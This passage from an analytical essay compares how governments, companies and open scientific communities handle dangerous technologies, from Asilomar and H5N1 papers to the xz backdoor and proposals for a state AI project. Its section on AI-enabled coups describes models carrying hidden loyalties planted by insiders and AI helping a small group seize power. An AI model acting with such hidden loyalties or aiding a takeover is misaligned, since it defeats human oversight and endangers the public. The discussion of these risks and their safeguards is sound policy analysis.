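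*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such outbreaks. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease virus escaped from a site in England that a government institute shared with Merial, a private vaccine manufacturer. The British government reported the outbreak within about three weeks of the escape. Countries must report animal diseases within 24 hours of confirming them and risk trade bans if they delay, while the rules for human diseases have no comparable penalty. Companies can be secretive too, as in 1955, when a report linking 37 polio cases to a vaccine from the American firm Wyeth stayed confidential. State ownership therefore seems a poor explanation for secrecy.

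In the summer of 2019, bacteria leaked from a state-owned plant in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines. Authorities detected the first infections that November, and a year later the city's health commission reported more than 10,500 cases. Dhawan and colleagues criticise the delays and the shortage of official data. Still, a civilian plant in an authoritarian state acknowledged a large accident far sooner than the Soviet military did, while the American weapons complex, though in a democracy, hid the Green Run for 36 years. These few cases suggest that weapons work contributes more to long secrecy than the political system does.

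Soviet documents support this. In January 1990, when the Foreign Ministry suggested sharing some information about Sverdlovsk, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that doing so would contradict the government's claim that it had never had biological weapons. Hoffman writes that the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

But the political system affected how far the lie could spread. The KGB could confiscate records from civilian hospitals, and for years the government did not publish even ordinary health statistics. Officials also lied to each other. Yeltsin said the official explanation at the time blamed a dog for spreading the disease, and in 1990 the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a misleading account of the programme. In the United States, by contrast, about five weeks after the discovery, Congress was questioning the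 CDC's director. By Yeltsin's account, the head of the KGB tried to get the Sverdlovsk weapons facilities closed, but the military moved the work to another region.

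## State laboratories: proposals for a government AI project

As far as the public knows, no government builds frontier AI models itself. Bostrom knew of no such project in mid-2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 still come from companies. A government can keep a huge programme secret, as the wartime bomb project showed, but a frontier AI project would be harder to hide. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Even a visible project could keep its purpose secret, though, since people living near Hanford could see the plant but did not know what it made.

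The main American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. It runs through the Department of Energy, which owns Los Alamos and Sandia. It had 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Twelve awards announced in October 2026 totalled $159 million, or about $13 million each. One will simulate a fusion device, and another will help design microchips that can survive in space. These projects apply AI to science, and there is no public sign that the mission is training a frontier model. An award of that size would cover only a small part of the cost of doing so. In 2024 Belfield estimated that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, and that the computers to run it cost roughly ten times as much.

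The Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, trains its own models, but they are not among the most capable. China's leading models come from companies such as DeepSeek. The Chinese government has many ways to influence those companies, so corporate and state projects may differ less there than they appear to.

### Is AI like the bomb?

The best-known proposal for a government project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 the commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

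Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful in one respect, which is that both technologies can put enormous responsibility on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a missile kills people within half an hour, on a president's order, whereas any damage from a released model comes later, through users the company may know nothing about. The problem of controlling who can launch a weapon therefore resembles only part of the problem with AI.

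The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison on other grounds in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"). AI grew out of private companies that made search engines and sold advertising, and he thinks the analogy with Los Alamos sanitises the danger. The American government started the bomb project and set its goal, but a government that took over AI now would inherit companies with shareholders, customers and products used around the world.

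Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, adds that inspectors can fence off a reactor and count its uranium, while AI consists of code and know-how that has already spread across borders. This is true of a finished model but less true of the equipment used to train it. Belfield points out that many of the steps in making advanced AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies, whereas every internationally controlled nuclear item has at least six manufacturers. A government could therefore control who trains a frontier model more easily than it could recover a stolen one.

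### An allied project

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading AI companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for governments that share the costs and receive technology and aircraft in proportion to their contributions. Allies could help pay for computing that may cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They also control things the United States needs, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that produce the most advanced chips. Belfield ranks the partnership against a company project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best score.

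| | Company | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe from catastrophic accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to worsen a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to misuse AI, for example against democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he is arguing for the option he ranks first on five of the seven counts. He expects a national project to guard its secrets best but alarm other countries most. The Manhattan Project partly supports his lower security score for the allied version, since the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British team. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns, which makes it a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to move quickly.

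### For and against nationalisation

The debate about state ownership became much louder in 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that a public fund take half the stock of the large AI companies, with voting rights. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would have the government step in if investors turn away. (This is Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's worry about concentrated power but disagree with his remedy, as they explain in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*.)

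The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the most combative case for a takeover in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He builds on claims by the companies' own leaders and allies, arguing that if AI is vital to national security and Altman is right to compare it to the atomic bomb, it is too important to leave with a few billionaires. He expects the companies to need a bailout when the AI boom ends, which would give the government leverage. It could then use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies put national security orders first, to set prices so low that they amount to near-confiscation.

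Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. He says it would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion in damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people. That description is unfair, because a threshold for one regulatory power does not make smaller harms legal. But he has reason to object to a company helping to decide when its own regulator may act.

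The legal route is a bigger problem for his argument. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and the following year Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman suggests reviving that power and, if necessary, adding sympathetic judges to the court. He wants to defend democracy, but his plan would remove legal limits on the president just as the president gained control of a decisive technology.

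In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against every form of state ownership, including minority stakes. He expects officials to choose which companies succeed, companies to compete for political favour and innovation to slow. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American air fares and routes. Its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, found it so captured by the airlines that he helped to abolish it. Thierer also notes that the Trump administration has used its special rights over U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. He fears that a government with similar rights over AI companies would use them to influence their models' answers.

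Thierer is more persuasive about politics than about safety. Slower innovation is a disadvantage if the main danger is falling behind China, but more than 1,100 employees of AI companies have asked for help slowing down. Khanna states the trade-off more fairly, writing that nationalising the frontier laboratories might produce safer AI but would probably also make it slower and less capable. He would limit the debate to those laboratories, since a small firm that builds a delivery app poses no comparable threat.

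The steel example still matters for safety because an owner has its own reasons to keep a plant running. Like the Atomic Energy Commission at Hanford, a government that owned the leading AI laboratory would have a conflict of interest whenever its regulators wanted to stop a training run.

Governments can also have a lot of control over companies they don't own. Bostrom describes how the Pentagon controls arms manufacturers, most of which have private shareholders. The Pentagon is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, stations inspectors in their factories and can require them to fill its orders first. The same methods would work on AI companies, although the government is a much smaller part of their market.

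### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison of the alternatives is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It finds that the effects of merging Western AGI projects into one on racing, concentration of power and theft are each uncertain in direction or size.

Merging Western projects would remove most of the rivalry between them, though teams inside one organisation can race each other too. It would also remove some useful competition. Rival companies examine each other's products, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers by being safer. Regulation could reduce harmful rivalry without a merger.

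The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If one American project pooled all the available chips, it might gain a larger lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal models or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could also slow the project and shrink its lead. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, and a government that had justified an AI project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead it was.

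The race model of Armstrong and colleagues helps show how much depends on China's reaction. The leader's safety in the model is its lead divided by the hostility between the teams, d/e. If American companies lead by 0.2 and hostility is 0.5, their safety is 0.4.

| | Lead, d | Hostility, e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
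| One project, China does not react | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| One project, hostility doubles | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| One project, hostility doubles and China catches up | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a larger lead doesn't help if the project that produces it increases the rival's fear just as much. China might well see a national project as a greater threat than several commercial AI companies.

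A single project could make AI models harder to steal because it would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government help. The companies need that help. Belfield reported in 2024 that none of them met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so they could not reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. But the government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. A single project would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources to keep trying.

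Forethought thinks that merging the projects would probably concentrate power, though it is unsure by how much. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work closely with the White House, making two centres of power less independent of each other. The government could write rules to counter these effects, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a monopoly could change such a policy, because it wouldn't face the risk of losing customers that makes competing companies share their technology.

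For this reason Forethought tentatively opposes centralising, while stressing that it could easily be wrong. Its conclusion depends partly on two assumptions. The first is that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many specialists estimate. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater might accept more concentration of power to reduce it. The second is that regulating the harmful effects of racing between Western companies is "pretty feasible". Two years later, the main American agreement with those companies is a voluntary accord without penalties. That weakens the case against a single project, though the same government would have to design and restrain that project.

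Some people think the question is moot because training will eventually cost so much that only one project remains. Forethought replies that rising costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make money.

### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain the most extreme danger of concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup needs soldiers to occupy the capital and officials to keep the government running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, special forces officers refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

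If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent. A president could replace reluctant staff with systems trained to obey the president personally. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, wait for the armed forces to adopt it, and later use it against them. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, break into computer systems and design weapons nobody else had.

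A single project would make several of these steps easier. Forethought notes that the project could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a rival, and that fewer independent experts would be able to discover a hidden loyalty. Having several companies would not remove the danger, since a disloyal insider could work at any of them.

The argument is about future AI, because today's systems cannot patrol a city or run a ministry. But in some jobs, commanders already need fewer people to cooperate. With Maven, about 20 soldiers matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. A group of 20 can still refuse an order, but it is far easier for commanders to find 20 people who will obey than 2,000.

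AI might also make coups harder. Developers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders, and such systems might refuse more consistently than frightened conscripts. That protection would last only as long as nobody could secretly retrain the systems, which is a reason for people outside the chain of command to inspect them and any changes made to them.

### Who would own it, and who would decide

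Bostrom prefers a model he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments worldwide, including governments that are rivals of the United States, could buy shares. He argues that this would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American state project, and supports the claim with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything.

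To calculate it, line up all of humanity from the smallest owner to the largest and plot how much of the total the poorest 10%, 20% and so on own together. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is

G = 1 − 2B

Suppose the United States nationalised AI and every American held an equal share. The curve would stay at zero for the 95.8% of humanity who are not American, then rise in a straight line to 100%. The area underneath is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021 and G is about 0.96. No standard database gives G for stock ownership worldwide, but Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92, slightly above the 0.89 for all wealth, because shares are more concentrated than other property. By this measure, stock ownership worldwide is slightly more equal than AI ownership would be under American nationalisation.

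However, the result depends heavily on the size of the American population. When a fraction p of humanity holds equal shares and everyone else has nothing, G is 1 − p. Any public project owned equally by more than about 10% of humanity would therefore have a lower G than the stock market. The United States and the allies in Belfield's proposal together have roughly 14% of the world's people, which gives 0.86. China alone has about 17%, which gives 0.83. By this measure, a Chinese state monopoly would be the fairest of these options, a conclusion few people who worry about concentrated power would accept.

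The coefficient is misleading here because it measures who owns a project, which can differ greatly from who controls it. Bostrom's example share structure includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom calls his numbers illustrative and would like votes to be widely spread, but he notes that a few people already hold controlling stakes in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

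Even where every share carries one vote, investment funds cast many of the votes for their customers. Three American fund managers control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens also let others decide for them. The comparison is weak, because citizens have one vote each, while investors have influence in proportion to their money. Nationalisation also separates ownership from control. Bostrom suggests that a citizen with an equal share in a state project might have no more say in it than American taxpayers had in the Manhattan Project.

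Two better arguments support Bostrom's proposal. First, a foreign government with a large stake in an American company would lose less if that company won, which should lower hostility, as a promise to share windfall profits would. Bostrom admits that this would not make China give up its own projects at present. Second, his model keeps the developer separate from the government that regulates it, so the government could still order the work to stop. But he expects that very fast progress would require officials to work inside the company, perhaps with the president involved. The more closely they worked with the company, the less independently the government could regulate it.

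### Brakes on a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI. Its proposals deal mainly with accidents and loss of control.

The most important proposal is a board of technical experts, led by civilians. Congress would give it the legal power to block decisions. A supermajority of the board would have to approve before the project could start training a large model, move to the later stages of training, use the model internally or give it access to more systems. Each time, the project would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The board's powers would be limited to technical safety, to keep it from becoming another small group with too much influence over how the country uses AI.

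Any technical employee could have a colleague on duty halt a training run at once, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. Under this rule, one worried OpenAI employee could have stopped the hacking tests on 27 June 2026, when the on-call team advised letting them continue. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage to about an hour's delay.

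Employees who disagreed with a decision could take the dispute to reviewers outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure, but Joseph Rotblat had nothing like it at Los Alamos.

Staff independent of those managing the risk would estimate it at each stage, and an inspector general with expertise in AI would audit the project. Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement to slow down, so that the government had an alternative to racing if safe development proved impossible.

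These measures would give a state project a better outside check than any American AI company has now. They would also avoid a weakness in company safety policies such as Anthropic's, which has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor gets ahead. A single national project would have no domestic competitor, though it could still cite China as a reason to relax its rules.

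Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as outside the scope of the proposals. Forethought suggests limiting the project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. People outside the project would then still have expertise and capable AI. But Forethought has not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules.

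Existing American oversight boards offer limited reassurance. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons plants, can enter the plants and make recommendations. The Department of Energy must reply to these recommendations but does not have to follow them. Congress did not create the board until 1988, more than forty years after Hanford began making plutonium.

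## Open communities: biologists from gene splicing to published virus research

Nobody can order an open community to stop its work the way a government can cancel its own AI project or a board can close a company's laboratory, so the community's members have to persuade one another. In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments in gene splicing, which joins DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, who chaired the group, writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone complied. Decades later, biologists found it much harder to agree on whether to publish research on dangerous viruses.

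### From a phone call to a worldwide halt

Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was using SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in hamsters, to study how genes work in animal cells. His student Janet Mertz planned to put some of the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn.

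His group lost its chance to be the first to copy foreign genes in bacteria because it was cautious. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz helped find a quick way to splice DNA in 1972 and could have gone on to copy the genes, but sterilised her samples instead. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, at other Californian laboratories, used the technique with bacterial genes and succeeded in March 1973. The law now recognises them as the inventors.

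Boyer described the result at a conference that June. This alarmed some of the scientists there, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. They published their request in September, a little over two years after Pollack's call and before anyone had been hurt.

The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee wrote the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside cells. The committee acknowledged that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay some worthwhile research.

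### What Asilomar agreed

The halt lasted until an international conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records 155 participants, including 21 journalists.

Participants at the conference agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. The lowest required lab coats and no eating at the bench, and the highest required airlocks, showers and treated exhaust air. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would still put off the most dangerous work, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs. The rules were to start strict and change as evidence came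 in.

The agreement was less harmonious than the statement suggests. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the halt without the proposed restrictions. On the last evening, lawyers talked about liability and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up controlling the research, which made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final draft.

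The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the draft as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Detailed guidelines followed in June 1976, less than two years after scientists first made their request to colleagues. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants.

### Why the halt held

Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their staff met at the same conferences and borrowed each other's materials. Boyer's laboratory, for example, supplied the enzyme that many of the others used to cut DNA. The scientists who asked for the halt were also giving up their own experiments. They asked for only about seven months, during which everyone could carry on with other research.

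The biologists also shared a funder. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that NIH paid for the vast majority of gene-splicing projects and could withhold support. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed. According to the library's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, other federal agencies made the few private laboratories in the field follow the guidelines. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH should not regulate research it paid for. NIH did have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission, though it met the objection partly by opening its committee's meetings to the public.

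Commercial pressure was weak in 1974 but growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique that November, during the halt, and Boyer's attempts to commercialise it led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Yi reports that a university team in San Francisco later broke the new safety rules in the race to copy the insulin gene. A valuable product was then close to being developed, though one breach does not prove that restraint had collapsed.

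The halt also bound only scientists who worked in the open. A Soviet delegate told the conference that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop weapons with the same technology, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

### Invitations and omissions

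Berg drew up the final invitation list himself. Most of the scientists on it were doing this kind of research, planning to do it or advising on its hazards, so many had a personal interest in seeing it resume. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be". Some also lacked relevant experience. When a British bacteriologist asked one panel's members whether they had handled germs that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had probably done too little of it.

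Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. No one from the group attended, and one member later said that inviting a single left-wing critic would have been "a set-up".

At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that if five or ten people died as a result of research on cancer viruses, it "might be a small price" for the lives it would save. His calculation may be defensible, but it shows why it mattered who attended, since the people who might die would want a say in it.

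The organisers also left the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, explain that time was short and such uses were remote. This defence is fair for human genes but weaker for biological weapons, which the organisers also excluded. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore called gene splicing "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled the subject out. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. The organisers left this out, and Berg offered a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. In 2025 a broader group met for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, with biological weapons on the agenda (Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*).

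### A good record and what explains it

By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of gene-splicing experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health from them. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching them.

The safety record stayed good after the rules were relaxed, so the experiments were probably much less dangerous than people had feared. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop, but it gives little evidence that their precautions would have contained a real threat. Berg had his own staff tested after the 1973 meeting, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, though nobody fell ill. Some may have got the antibodies from polio vaccine, since early batches contained the virus, but laboratory work could also have exposed them.

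### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for human flu. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin, both with American government money. H5N1 rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. But by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections, or 59%, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virologist Peter Palese thought the true rate was lower because mild cases go uncounted.

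The teams wanted to know which genetic changes health agencies should look for in wild viruses. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011, before anyone had reviewed the risks of publishing it, and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*).

The journals *Science* and *Nature* had the papers. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice, but the board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. In December its members unanimously recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work, because they thought "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication". Approved researchers would still receive the full versions.

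In January 2012, 40 flu researchers began a voluntary pause on such experiments (*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). It was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. Meanwhile, opinion on the papers shifted. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a practical way to share the details only with the people who needed them. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government, which did have legal power, required Fouchier to obtain an export licence and then granted it. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

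The researchers had paused the experiments but had not agreed on what to do with the results they already had. NIH could have stopped the work most easily by asking harder questions before funding it. The US government later did something similar when it withheld money for some research of this kind from 2014 to 2017.

### The horsepox paper

American funding rules barely applied to the next dispute. In January 2018 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported in the journal *PLOS ONE* that it had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine from the virus, paid for the work. Horsepox is not a significant danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which a global vaccination campaign had eradicated by 1980. Noyce and Evans (2018) conceded in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing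 debate about dual use research* that the same methods could be used to make smallpox.

Tonix could have declined to fund the work, the university could have refused to host it, and any journal could have rejected the paper. At least two did, but *PLOS ONE* published it after its own committee on research open to misuse judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Thiel (2018), the paper's academic editor, defended that decision in *Synthetic viruses*, arguing that the paper made no major difference to the chance of smallpox returning. Much of the information was already in print, and DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, thought that publication might help only people who were already experienced. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that publication lowered the technical hurdles and that its benefits did not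 justify doing so. These positions are closer than they sound, because even a small increase in risk matters when most people alive have never been vaccinated against smallpox.

The argument about benefits was weaker. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found little scientific support for using horsepox as a vaccine and even less of a business case. In 2019 American regulators approved another company's smallpox vaccine, which was based on a different virus.

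### Why publication is different

A laboratory can destroy a virus sample, but after a journal retracts a paper, readers still have their copies and remember what they learned. Even a paper published without its methods shows that something is possible, which spares other people a long search that might have failed. An editor can therefore correct a mistaken decision to withhold a paper by publishing it later, but cannot undo a mistaken decision to publish.

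Withholding research also does harm, especially if an outbreak starts before the findings are released. Vaccine developers need to know how a virus is changing, and laboratories in countries with infected poultry need to know which changes are dangerous. Openness also exposes mistakes. Fuller data on the bird flu experiments showed that the altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. After the Sverdlovsk leak, by contrast, secrecy kept useful medical evidence from doctors for 13 years.

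These arguments favour the bird flu papers more than the horsepox paper. Hundreds of surveillance laboratories could use a list of warning signs, and any secret shared that widely would probably leak. A vaccine company, however, can show its methods to regulators in confidence.

### When one laboratory is enough

Suppose that n laboratories could each publish a result that would do more harm than good, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

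1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, that chance is 23% for five laboratories, 64% for twenty and 99% for a hundred. This can happen even if nobody is reckless, because the most optimistic laboratory decides for all of them. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. Giving every laboratory a veto would cause the opposite problem, since the most nervous one could block valuable work. In 1974 a veto might have blocked the research that led to synthetic insulin.

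Laboratories that talk to each other before acting do better than the formula suggests. Berg initially thought his experiment was safe, but changed his mind after conversations that began with a call from Pollack. A shared funder or supplier also helps, because someone who disagrees with the group still needs the funder's money or the supplier's materials. The horsepox team had a company paying for the work and needed only one journal willing to publish it.

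Physicists faced the same problem in 1939, when a few of them asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany, an episode recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and others followed. A second attempt in 1940 worked better because American journals agreed to send sensitive papers to a committee that could hold them back. The arrangement depended on scientists needing journals to reach readers. Today a biologist can post a manuscript online without asking a journal, and an AI developer can release a model the same way.

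## Open communities: the xz software backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer, discovered that one of the two people in charge of xz, a free compression library, had hidden a backdoor in it. A library is code that other programs use, and a backdoor is a secret way into a computer. This one would have let whoever planted it run commands on a great many servers without logging in. Freund caught it before it reached the versions of Linux that most servers run. Anyone can read an open community's work, which should be a strong defence against hidden dangers, but the backdoor nearly got past it.

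### An unpaid hobby

The programmer Lasse Collin and others designed the xz format between 2005 and 2008. It makes files about 30% smaller than the older gzip format does, so it became a common way to package software for Linux. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had also changed the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. As a side effect, that program now loaded xz, which few administrators can have known.

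Collin did most of the work on xz alone and without pay. He had no contract with the companies that relied on it and no obligation to them.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened from public emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small improvement to xz in October 2021, and more followed. In April 2022 a stranger called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else.

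Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks the attacker probably invented both people. The pressure from impatient users that Collin responded to was therefore probably faked, unlike the competition Boeing's managers faced.

The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Tan was a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the software, and could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept (2024)). Tan first published a release in March 2023. Two days later Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests free software, and in January 2024 took control of the project's web page.

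Tan earned this trust with real work, writing more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such an attacker is still hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic honest contributor. Tan's first known change, made to another project in 2021, replaced a piece of code with a less secure version, an early clue that nobody noticed at the time (Schneier, 2024, in *XZ Utils Backdoor*).

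Tan released the version with the backdoor on 24 February 2024 and then urged Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt it, while another apparently invented person lobbied Debian. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. The operation took skill and more than two years of patiently deceiving one volunteer, which has led many people to suspect a government's intelligence service.

### Half a second

Freund works for Microsoft, but xz was not part of his job. He was running a development version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he had seen several odd symptoms over some weeks before he worked out the cause. He warned Debian and other distributors privately on 28 March and told the public the next day.

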